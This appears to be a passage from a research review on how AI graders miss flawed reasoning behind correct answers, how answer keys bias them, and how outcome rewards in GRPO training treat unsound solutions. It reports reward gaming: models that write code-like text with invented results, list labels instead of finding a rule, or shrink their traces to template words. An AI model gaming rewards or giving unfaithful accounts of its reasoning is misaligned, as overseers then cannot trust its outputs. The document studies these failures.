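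Jia and Mu's categories also leave out the case that matters most here, where a model follows a false step and still reaches the right answer. If the model follows a misread pack size of 11 and answers 4, the continuation can't count as followed because the answer is right. They instruct the judge to treat an error that cancels out as ignored.

### When the argument and the model disagree

An answer can depend on a false step logically, because the written argument relies on it, causally, because the model used it to produce the answer, in both ways, or in neither. In the pen solution, the answer depends logically on the line about packs of 11. If changing the 11 in that line to 7 makes the model answer 6, the answer also depends on it causally. In that case, the model used the false premise and reached the correct answer only because of rounding.

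Suppose the model still answers 4 after the change to 7. Its answer apparently doesn't depend on that line, even though the written argument does. Under the causal test, the misreading is harmless, and the model may well get the answer for 45 pupils right. But the result also shows that the written argument didn't produce the answer. The teacher can still buy 4 packs, but a grader has no grounds for crediting the model with the reasoning on the page. However, the model may have noticed that 7 was wrong and gone back to the question without saying so. Repeating the test with several numbers, including some close to 11, would make the result less likely to mislead.

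A step can also influence the model even when the argument doesn't need it. Suppose a trace begins with the false remark that schools always buy 4 packs, then correctly divides 40 by 12 and rounds up. A grader who crosses out the remark is left with a correct solution. But if changing the remark to "6 packs" makes the model answer 6, the model was getting its answer from the remark rather than the division. Such influence can also be useful. In the base-16 problem, the argument for 19 bits didn't need the earlier mistaken figure of 20, but the mismatch between them led the model to check its work.

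Some false steps affect neither the argument nor the answer. If the model gives the answer and then miscounts the spare pens, the argument doesn't need that count, and the count can't have influenced the answer, which the model had already written.

### Do traces deserve grades as reasoning?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) think that graders should not read traces this way at all. They accept that writing a trace helps a model reach better answers, but deny that people can rely on the text to explain how it did so. They warn that a trace that sounds human may only create false trust, and cite an experiment in which showing people traces made them more likely to accept wrong answers. They want users to check the solution itself.

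The trace-swapping experiments behind this position come from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a correct path, and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. A program could check every move in the records that the trained models wrote. On familiar mazes, one model found a valid path 79.9 per cent of the time, and 97.7 per cent of those paths came with a valid search record. Another model, trained on cave-like mazes, found a valid path 56.2 per cent of the time, and 81.1 per cent of those paths came with a valid record.

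The researchers then paired each training maze with the search record of a different maze. A model trained on these swapped records found 83.3 per cent of paths on the first kind of maze, slightly more than the model trained on correct records, although none of the records it produced were valid. A model trained without any records found 10 per cent. When the training mazes were cave-like, swapping the records improved performance on one unfamiliar type of maze from 62.1 to 95.4 per cent.

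This is good evidence that a trace can help without making sense to a reader. Quanta Magazine reports a similar result from 2024, in which strings of dots worked in place of a written chain of thought. But the swap took place in the training data, so it shows that a model can learn to use meaningless text, not that a model trained on meaningful text ignores the meaning. Judging by the 97.7 per cent figure, correct training records seem to have kept the trace and the answer closely aligned on familiar mazes, though the link weakened on harder ones.

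Researchers who think the trace helps produce the answer can cite experiments that edit it. If someone changes 3 apples to 7 in a line of the trace and the model then answers 12, the model is using what the line means. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues likewise found sentences that changed the conclusion of the reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues object to users treating the trace as an explanation, but they say they have no quarrel with research on how traces help the model, and they mention *Thought Anchors* as an example.

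It is hard to tell whether a frontier model's answer depended on a false step. For its 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it.

The newest evidence supports some of Kambhampati's caution. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a statement follows from a long chain of facts and rules. The researchers examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro's traces and OpenAI's summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning. In 91 cases the models correctly answered "not provable", but only 11 per cent of the traces named the missing fact. A model can get a yes-or-no question right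 without finding the gap, though the figure doesn't separate traces that gave a false reason from those that were vague.

Kambhampati's advice to check the solution still allows grading the reasoning when it is part of the solution, as in a proof. A false step in a proof is a defect however the model came to write it. But if the grade is meant to measure how the model reaches its answers, a grader who finds "11 pens" in the trace still has to test whether the model used it.

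## How well graders find errors behind correct answers

All the tests so far assume that someone has already found the false step. That step is hard to find when the final answer is correct, because the answer gives no sign of an error. A grader who works out that the teacher needs 4 packs of pens, and then sees 4 on the answer line, may not look closely at the line about packs of 11. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as a known bias of AI graders called "fallacy oversight", in which the grader ignores faulty steps and considers only whether the result is right.

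### Solutions with planted flaws

Sun and colleagues tested nine leading models both as solvers and as graders. They took sound solutions to school and competition maths problems and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer, producing 1,001 solutions this way. They deleted a fact from the question or a step from the solution, shuffled the steps, or had a model write circular reasoning. An example of circular reasoning is solving 3x − 5 = 7 by asserting that x must be 4 because only 4 keeps the equation in balance.

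The models graded each solution from 0 to 3. Sun and colleagues counted any grade below 3 as correct for a flawed solution, and only a 3 as correct for a sound one.

All nine models solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. They also graded well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. Every model gave full marks to at least 90.5 per cent of the sound solutions, and to no more than 2.6 per cent of those with bad reasoning and a wrong answer. But when bad reasoning came with a right answer, OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25.2 per cent of the solutions and GPT-5 only 51.6 per cent. Claude Fable 5 did best, marking down 83.4 per cent.

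The researchers gave 195 American adults the same tasks, using grade-school problems. The adults solved 80.8 per cent of the problems and marked down 74.5 per cent of the flawed but correct solutions, which was better than most of the models. But they were also harsher on sound solutions, giving full marks to only 83.1 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours people because the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse.

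### How a right answer sways the verdict

Sun and colleagues think the models have "answer confirmation bias", and they first looked for it by having another model classify the graders' traces, or summaries of them where the developer keeps the traces private. Its labels matched a human's in about three-quarters of 100 cases. The graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, then either missed the flaw or excused it.

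In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. The damaged solution shows that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the answer, 25, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the missing step but gave full marks, on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

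A trace may not show what produced a verdict, so the researchers also examined the activations of open models, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these numbers whether a solution was sound. For GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe was about 89 per cent accurate on solutions that the model had graded correctly. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted as sound, the probe was right less than half the time.

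This result is weaker than it looks because the model's verdict was correct in every example used to train the probe. The probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead of the soundness of the reasoning, in which case it would fail whenever the model's verdict was wrong.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment called patching. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had marked correct, added 1 to the final answer to make it wrong, and recorded the model's activations at that answer. They then had the model grade the original solution again, but replaced its activations at the correct answer with those recorded at the wrong one. Across four open models, this changed between 52.2 and 85.6 per cent of the verdicts from correct to incorrect.

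So the answer affects the verdict. But a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution, even for a grader that sees nothing wrong with the reasoning. In one case, GPT-oss-20B had passed an algebra solution that consisted of empty phrases about "foundational principles". After patching, it rejected the solution because one coefficient was 22 instead of 21, which doesn't show that it had recognised the argument was empty.

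Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a similar pattern when models judged their own work. They asked ten models to write deliberately flawed explanations and later to judge whether they were valid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two tasks averaged 0.79 when the answer was wrong and 0.58 when it was right. With right answers, scores ranged from −0.05 for GPT-5 to 1.00 for GPT-4o. A low score could also mean that the model failed to write a flawed explanation.

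### Is it bias or a lenient standard?

A solution with shuffled or missing steps may contain no false statement. A teacher might give full marks for Henry's 25 miles because the missing subtraction is obvious. Yeadon and colleagues also tell their graders not to count an omitted step as an error. Some of the models' apparent failures could therefore come from applying a more lenient standard.

Sun and colleagues' figures for each type of flaw help to test this. The table shows how often two open models rejected the flawed solutions and how often a second probe identified them as flawed. The researchers trained this probe on all kinds of cases, including those that fooled the model.

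| Planted flaw | GPT-oss-20B rejected | Probe detected | Qwen3-235B rejected | Probe detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

The models' activations usually showed that the steps were out of order, yet the models often passed these solutions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the right answer overrode what the models had detected. The figures are equally consistent with lenient grading, in which a model notices that the steps are out of order and decides that it doesn't matter.

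The instructions for the main experiment make that defence harder to accept for shuffled steps. In one of the six sample gradings, a solution gets 1 out of 3 only because its steps are in the wrong order, so a grader who ignores the order isn't following the instructions. The instructions are less clear about missing steps, since they mention "logical leaps" but give no example of one. People did little better than chance on these solutions too.

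The sample gradings give a solution with missing premises 0, so a lenient standard can't explain why the open models passed roughly three in ten such solutions. The probes did about as well as the models, which suggests that the models didn't detect the missing premises. Sun and colleagues also told open models outright to reject any solution with gaps or invented premises, even if its answer was right. The models still graded flawed solutions with correct answers much less accurately than sound ones.

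### Graders trained to check each step

Process reward models also miss many of these errors, even though developers train them to score individual steps. Sun and colleagues tested three of them and a newer scoring model called Jev, and the models caught between 41.6 and 67.8 per cent of the flawed solutions with correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the highest rate, but it caught 93.8 per cent of flawed solutions with wrong answers. Missing steps were again the hardest errors to detect, with rates of 18 to 49 per cent. A model that scores each step largely in isolation can overlook a gap between two true steps.

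These models also struggle with errors that were not planted. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave eleven of them 521 model-written solutions that reached the right answer but had at least one faulty step. The models' average rate of locating the error ranged from 3.8 to 58.1 per cent, and only the team's own two new models exceeded 50 per cent.

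How developers label the training data partly explains this. A common method has a model continue from each step several times and labels the step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. A false step that doesn't affect the answer usually passes this test, so the reward model learns to accept it.

### What an answer key adds

Developers often give AI graders the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether the key helps graders check the reasoning or only the final answer. They had eight models grade the 237 physics solutions described earlier. Of these solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer and an error in the reasoning, and 24 had a right answer despite an error. The graders had to say whether a solution contained any false step and, if so, identify the first one.

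Each grader worked once without the answer key and once with it. The instructions said the key was correct but warned that a solution could reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

The researchers measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a grader flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. With the key, the graders' mean score rose from 0.637 to 0.796.

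Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where detection rose by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, detection fell from about 52 to 44 per cent. With so few solutions, the true change could be anything from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the experiment doesn't show that the key makes graders worse at finding these errors, but it also gives no sign that the key helps.

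The overall score can be misleading. A rule that ignores the reasoning and flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the key catches all 83 wrong answers but none of the 24 errors behind right ones. It therefore flags 77.6 per cent of the flawed solutions, and it passes every sound one, so its balanced accuracy is 0.888. That is higher than the graders' average with the key and higher than the best grader's score without it.

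The key also made two graders of very different ability look almost equally good at checking physics when tested only on flawed solutions with wrong answers. With it, Qwen3-32B caught 96.2 per cent of these solutions and Claude Fable 5 caught 98.8 per cent. Without it, Qwen3-32B scored 0.528, hardly better than chance, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844.

Most of the 24 errors had no bearing on the answer, and only two invalidated the argument for it. Missing a slip in a side remark does less harm than missing a failed argument, and two cases are too few to show how well graders find failed arguments. But the graders were instructed to find any false step, and they missed about half of the errors.

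### When the key is wrong

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the graders false keys. For 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers, they replaced the key with the solution's own wrong answer and left everything else unchanged. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true key and 38.9 points lower than with no key.

The false key even made graders pass solutions whose errors they had found without a key. In 177 cases, a grader working without a key correctly identified the first false step. The same graders passed only two of those solutions when they had the true key, but 98 when they had a false key that matched the wrong answer.

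A wrong answer key could also lead graders to report errors that weren't there. When the researchers gave graders a wrong key for 50 sound solutions, the share flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9 per cent of the newly flagged cases, the grader blamed a specific intermediate step instead of the conclusion, so someone reading the grader's report would have no reason to suspect the key.

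Stronger graders were no less vulnerable to false answer keys. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3 per cent of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no key, but 19.2 per cent when it had a false key that matched the wrong answer.

Answer keys described as correct are often wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the keys they used in their main experiment, but other users of the test may not. If a model makes the same mistake as the key, a grader who reasonably trusts the key will probably pass the solution.

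*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reported similar results from an earlier experiment on marking students' physics answers. When AI graders received a deliberately false model solution, they gave some correct answers almost no marks, but they still ranked good answers above bad ones fairly well.

Graders don't always defer to the answer key, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones, and many graders ignored the new key and relied on what they already knew. Question difficulty may explain the difference, because a model that can't solve a hard physics problem has less basis for rejecting a false key than a model that is sure of a fact.

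### Pupils with the right answer and the wrong method

Many of the errors in these experiments were artificial or minor. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied errors that a teacher would want to correct. It used 20,964 responses by real pupils to 15 maths questions on the Eedi learning platform. Each pupil chose an answer and briefly explained it. Expert raters found 343 responses (1.6 per cent) in which the pupil chose the right answer but had a misconception.

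Two questions accounted for 71 per cent of these cases. One asked for (−8) − (−5). Some pupils subtracted 5 from 8 and made the result negative because the question contained negative numbers. That gives −3, which is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. The other question asked for A in A/10 = 9/15, where a common faulty method also gives the right number. Questions without such a coincidence hid very few misconceptions, with a rate of 0.06 per cent for 2y = 24.

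The researchers tested whether models could find these cases, using 61 they had kept out of the training data. T5, a small model they had trained for this task, found 57 per cent of them, although it was almost perfect at recognising misconceptions behind wrong answers. It seems to have learned that a right answer means right reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model with no special training, found 84 per cent.

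Hidden misconceptions are so rare that a teacher who used Gemini to find them would still have to check about 4.3 false alarms for each real one.

In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) tested one model, Gemma 4 26B, with and without a mark scheme describing the expected method as well as the answer. The scheme didn't help Gemma find more misconceptions, but it reduced the share of sound responses wrongly flagged from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. This resembles the physics result, where the key made graders more likely to pass sound solutions but no better at finding errors behind right answers.

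Pupils' explanations averaged only 16 words, which limits what any grader can learn from them. Gemma labelled some of the hidden misconceptions as unclear, and in most of those cases the human raters couldn't name a specific misconception either.

### People also judge by results

People had trouble with flawed solutions that reached correct answers in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and psychologists have long studied a related habit called outcome bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of a well-known 1988 experiment, this time with 692 people. Participants read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life but killed 8 per cent of patients. They then learned that he had the operation and whether it succeeded, and rated the decision from −3 to 3.

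When the doctor made the decision, participants rated it 1.81 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases. When the patient made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Even the 44 participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated decisions higher when the operation succeeded.

In grading maths, a right answer to a hard problem is good evidence of sound reasoning, whereas one successful operation is very weak evidence that the risk was worth taking. Most of the physics solutions with right answers, for example, contained no error. A right answer therefore justifies more confidence in a solution, but the grader still needs to check the steps.

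Appeal judges make a similar mistake when they call an error harmless because they are convinced the defendant is guilty. They use their belief in guilt as an answer key, but nobody has verified it, and DNA exonerations show that it is sometimes wrong.

### How to grade more reliably

A grader can avoid some of this influence by judging the reasoning before seeing the key. Yeadon and colleagues tried a version of this by showing graders their earlier verdicts along with the true key and letting them revise. The graders then identified the exact first false step in 41.8 per cent of the flawed solutions, compared with 26.1 per cent without the key and 37.9 per cent when they had it from the start.

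Compared with only being asked to think again, seeing the answer key raised the share of false alarms that graders withdrew by 41.4 percentage points. But it also raised the share of correct flags they withdrew on solutions with right answers by 18.9 points. It would be safer to keep the first verdict on record and have someone check any flag that a grader withdraws only because the answer matches the key.

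A grader without the answer key can still solve the problem and use its own answer as the key, as many of Sun and colleagues' graders did. Hiding the solution's conclusion doesn't seem to help either. When Yeadon and colleagues showed graders one step at a time, balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 0.614, partly because each step gave graders another chance to raise a false alarm.

Anyone testing graders should report missed errors and false alarms separately. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97.2 per cent of the flawed physics solutions, the highest rate without a key, but it also flagged 92.2 per cent of the sound ones. They should also split missed errors by whether the final answer was right, because a grader can catch nearly all the wrong answers without reading the argument.

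Graders should also say which step is wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of graders on difficult maths, scores this separately from the verdict on the whole solution. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) also treats blaming the wrong step as a different failure from passing a bad solution or rejecting a good one. Naming the step lets someone else check the claim, which matters because graders given a wrong answer key often reported errors in correct steps. It also lets them test whether the error mattered.

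Even experts find it difficult to identify errors behind correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a debate between AI models. The two sets of labels agreed in 79.3 per cent of cases on whether a solution contained an error, but when both named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51.4 per cent of the time. A low score for locating errors can therefore partly reflect disagreement about where an error begins.

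If the reasoning is too brief to judge, the grader can ask a follow-up question. Imran and Bulathwela suggest a similar problem on which the suspected misconception would give a wrong answer, though they haven't yet tried this with pupils. They also advise question writers to check whether common mistakes lead to the right answer and, if so, to change the numbers. For example, a teacher testing subtraction of negative numbers can ask for (−5) − (−8) instead of (−8) − (−5), so that the faulty rule gives a wrong answer.

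## How outcome rewards treat flawed but correct solutions

Because graders miss so many errors behind right answers, developers often train models with outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer. Unlike an appeal court that upholds a right result on other grounds, an outcome reward doesn't supply a better reason for the answer. The pen solution for 40 pupils therefore gets full marks even though it misreads the pack size.

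### How group-relative training works

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, or a close variant of it. The model attempts each question several times, and the formula compares each solution's reward, rᵢ, with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The result, Aᵢ, is the solution's advantage. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage.

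If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25. Before scaling, each right solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of -0.25. A right solution therefore gets a larger advantage on a hard question, where the mean reward is lower, than on an easy one. If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

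Every word in a solution gets the same advantage, so in the pen solution, the misread number gets the same reinforcement as the correct decision to round up.

### Why sound reasoning can still gain

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding only correct final answers still favours sound reasoning. Sound solutions reach the right answer more often, so they earn more reward on average.

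Suppose a share s of the model's solutions are sound and reach the right answer at rate a. The rest are unsound and reach it at rate b. The mean reward is then

μ = sa + (1 − s)b

Subtracting this mean from each group's success rate gives the average advantage before scaling:

- sound solutions: a − μ = (1 − s)(a − b)
- unsound solutions: b − μ = −s(a − b)

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these numbers but not their signs. If a is greater than b, sound solutions become more likely on average and unsound ones less likely.

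For example, if 100 solutions have s = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the mean reward is 0.54, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.46 and each wrong answer has one of −0.54.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sound solutions | 36 | 4 | +0.36 |
| 60 unsound solutions | 18 | 42 | −0.24 |

The unsound solutions score below zero on average only because 42 of them fail. The 18 that reach the correct answer by luck get +0.46, the same as the sound solutions that succeed, and they make up a third of all rewarded solutions. The four sound solutions that make an error at the end get −0.54, the same as the worst failures.

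### When unsound reasoning succeeds more often

The pressure towards sound reasoning depends on the gap between a and b. In the next table, s stays at 0.4 and a stays at 0.9 while b increases.

| Success rate of unsound solutions (b) | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, unsound | Advantage of each right answer | Unsound share of rewarded solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.36 | −0.24 | +0.46 | 33% |
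| 0.60 | +0.18 | −0.12 | +0.28 | 50% |
| 0.80 | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.16 | 57% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | 60% |
| 0.95 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.07 | 61% |

When unsound reasoning reaches correct answers as often as sound reasoning, the reward no longer distinguishes between them. If it reaches them more often, training favours unsound reasoning. This could happen if slips in long, careful solutions lead to more wrong answers than a shortcut that nearly always works on the training questions.

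The choice of questions largely determines b. A blind guess between four options is right a quarter of the time, and a guess between true and false is right half the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the success of flawed reasoning as a mixture of such guessing and a systematic preference for certain options. It proposes changing the wrong options while leaving the question and the right answer alone, so that flawed reasoning succeeds less often. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

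The pen problem shows the same effect. If a developer trains on problems with classes of 41 to 60 pupils instead of 20 to 40, the misreading's success rate falls from 76 to 55 per cent, and the developer doesn't have to read any solutions.

### What the proof assumes

Wen and colleagues assume that a model is more likely to reach a correct answer when its reasoning is sound than when it is flawed. They think this is usually true because models learn strong logical habits in pretraining. But they accept that a model may also have learned a bias that happens to produce right answers, and that training could reinforce that bias.

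The proof also assumes a large group of solutions. On average, training favours sound reasoning in small groups too, because the answer is the only part of a solution that affects its advantage. But chance has a larger effect in any one small group. If only 1 of 16 attempts at a hard question is right, and that one is a guess, the guess gets all the positive reinforcement. The proof also uses a simplified training step that leaves out clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change the model.

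A more serious problem is that b may rise during training. Wen and colleagues expect a to rise and b to fall, which would widen the gap, but their proof doesn't show that b falls. The reward pushes b upwards because it reinforces unsound solutions that reach the correct answer and discourages those that don't.

Suppose each round of training multiplies the chance of every right solution by the same factor. In the example, the 36 sound and 18 unsound solutions that were right stay in a ratio of two to one. By the end of training, when every answer is right, the sound share has risen from 40 to 67 per cent, as the theorem predicts, but a third of the solutions are still unsound. Since a and b have both reached 1, the reward can't improve the reasoning further.

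Real models don't learn each solution separately. A shortcut that works on one question may fail on another, and the penalty for failing can make the model less likely to use it on any question. This should favor sound methods, which work on more questions. The calculation above leaves out that benefit, and we can only learn how large it is from experiments.

### What happens to the reasoning during training

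Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on about 17,000 maths questions and had a smaller model judge the reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but many of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, correct answers increased faster than sound reasoning did.

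Wen and colleagues also re-examined a result that had made some researchers doubt this kind of training. If models get many attempts at each question and need only one right answer, one without this training eventually catches up with a trained one. That suggests training only makes a model quicker to find answers it could already reach. When Wen's team counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was also sound, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, even with 1,024 attempts. Its lead was much smaller on two easier tests, and it showed no improvement on a test with many physics problems.

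By contrast, in the training run by Ding and colleagues, the share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30 per cent, much as in the idealised calculation. The two teams used different models and different AI judges, and either difference may explain the disagreement. Ding and colleagues also found that correct solutions were most often flawed on questions the model seldom solved.

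*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) suggests that outcome rewards may not improve reasoning on the questions where better reasoning would help most. It compares solutions that reached the right answer on easy questions, on questions the model could learn, and on questions it failed to learn. GPT-5-mini's scores for the reasoning showed no effective improvement on the last group during training. In one solution from that group, the model began with a correct analysis, made serious mistakes while working through the cases, and still reached the right answer.

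In some settings, reasoning gets worse during training with outcome rewards. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a training run on problems that combine text with images. Outcome rewards raised accuracy from 51 to 54 per cent, but the share of solutions whose reasoning didn't match their answer rose from 6 per cent at step 60 to 19 per cent at step 140.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

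Programming allows a more controlled experiment, because a developer can add tests that expose a faulty method. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two sets of models on the same 250 short Python tasks. Zhang rewarded one set for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a newer collection of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated each run five times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

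About 15 per cent of the programs that passed the original tests failed the newer ones. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these and found that 47.6 per cent were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. So roughly 7 per cent of the rewards went to programs with bugs.

Those rewards had little effect on the models' abilities. The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but scored 0.20 points lower on new tasks, which Zhang graded with the newer tests. The 90 per cent confidence interval ranged from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower.

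Training seems to have preserved the kinds of wrong programs the models already wrote, without teaching them to write more. Untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of rewards going to programs that failed the newer tests stayed flat. In the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick.

The advantage formula helps explain why the wrong programs didn't disappear either. Within a group, right and wrong programs that passed received the same advantage. In 11.9 per cent of the groups with at least one passing program, the newer tests rejected every program that had passed, so those programs got all the positive reinforcement.

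These results come from small models and short runs of 400 steps, in which the models improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new tasks from the same collection. The data don't rule out a loss of 0.74 points, which would be more than a quarter of that improvement. Zhang found no growth in wrongly rewarded programs when two other small models trained for 800 steps, but for one of them the experiment had about a 63 per cent chance of missing a four-point rise.

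### Errors that average out and errors that models learn

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately added errors to the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on similar Python tasks and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of solutions. At error rates up to 20 per cent, the model's average score stayed within 1 point of its score when trained with accurate results. At 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower, and at 40 per cent it fell substantially.

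Reversing a whole group's results reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times its normal value. With p = 0.2, learning still goes in the right direction at 60 per cent of normal strength, and the direction stays right until p reaches 0.5. Plesner and colleagues caution that their estimates are uncertain, since the true effect at 20 per cent could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They also found worse performance when they reversed the results of individual solutions at a 10 per cent rate.

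They redrew these errors each time the model returned to a question, so a wrong solution that earned a reward once would probably not earn it again. A flawed solution that reliably reaches the right answer, such as dividing 40 by 11 and rounding up, would earn the reward every time, so it doesn't behave like random noise.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) studies reward errors that a model can learn to exploit. The researchers trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which let them check every answer exactly. With accurate rewards, the models went from about 20 to 90 per cent correct. The researchers then rewarded any output that contained a certain word, whether or not its answer was right.

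When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and mostly still did the sum properly, but they improved less than they should have. When it was "python", they learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and they lost almost all their ability to do the sums. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports accuracies of 85.6 per cent with accurate rewards, 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python".

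Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the outputs y that contain pattern t

A\*(y) is the advantage an output would have if the checker made no mistakes. A pattern's conditional advantage is the average of A\*(y) over outputs that contain it, the same calculation as the average advantage for unsound solutions. Rewarding a common pattern tends to stall progress if the pattern usually comes with better answers than average, and can make the model forget how to do the task if it comes with worse ones. A rare pattern with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear before it has much effect.

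The checker's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how much harm its errors would do. In one test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true one, and progress stalled. When the researchers made it accept wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more harm because it pushed the model in one direction. Random errors and false rejections mostly just slowed learning.

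These results fit with Zhang's. The wrongly rewarded Python programs had bugs specific to their tasks, so the model couldn't learn one habit that would earn rewards on every task. The arithmetic models could use one word on every question, and they had far more progress to lose.

Flawed reasoning behind right answers can resemble either case. Misreading 12 as 11 helps on some questions and hurts on others, like a bug in one program. The habit of checking a few small cases and assuming the pattern continues works on many competition problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test where models were supposed to work out a general rule, but the checker verified only that each example was labelled correctly. Models trained on it learned to list the labels one by one, and one model did this on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks.

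If the answer key is right, a flawed solution earns a reward only when its answer is right, so rewarding it shouldn't make accuracy on the training questions collapse as it did with "python". Training is more likely to stall. In the arithmetic experiment, learning stopped once nearly every output earned a reward, and the same can happen when training on reasoning once nearly every answer is right. Egashira and colleagues largely fixed the stalled runs by using a perfect checker once every ten steps. An occasional careful check of the reasoning might help in the same way, but they did not test that.

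### Whether the model still uses its reasoning

An outcome reward also gives a model no direct reason to use the trace it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the trace short at every point and making the model answer immediately. Their score for causal importance is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

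T is the length of the trace in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The probability that the model gives its original answer is pₖ after the first k tokens and p_T after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are. The score is close to zero if the model is already sure of "4 packs" before it starts writing, and higher if "4" becomes likely only after the division.

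A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the trace and ask another model to follow the reasoning, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 if they don't.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 40 tasks, including puzzles, algebra and sorting. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. When they trained a Llama model of similar size on futoshiki, a number puzzle, its reasoning trace shrank to the words "reasoning process here", which came from the template in its instructions.

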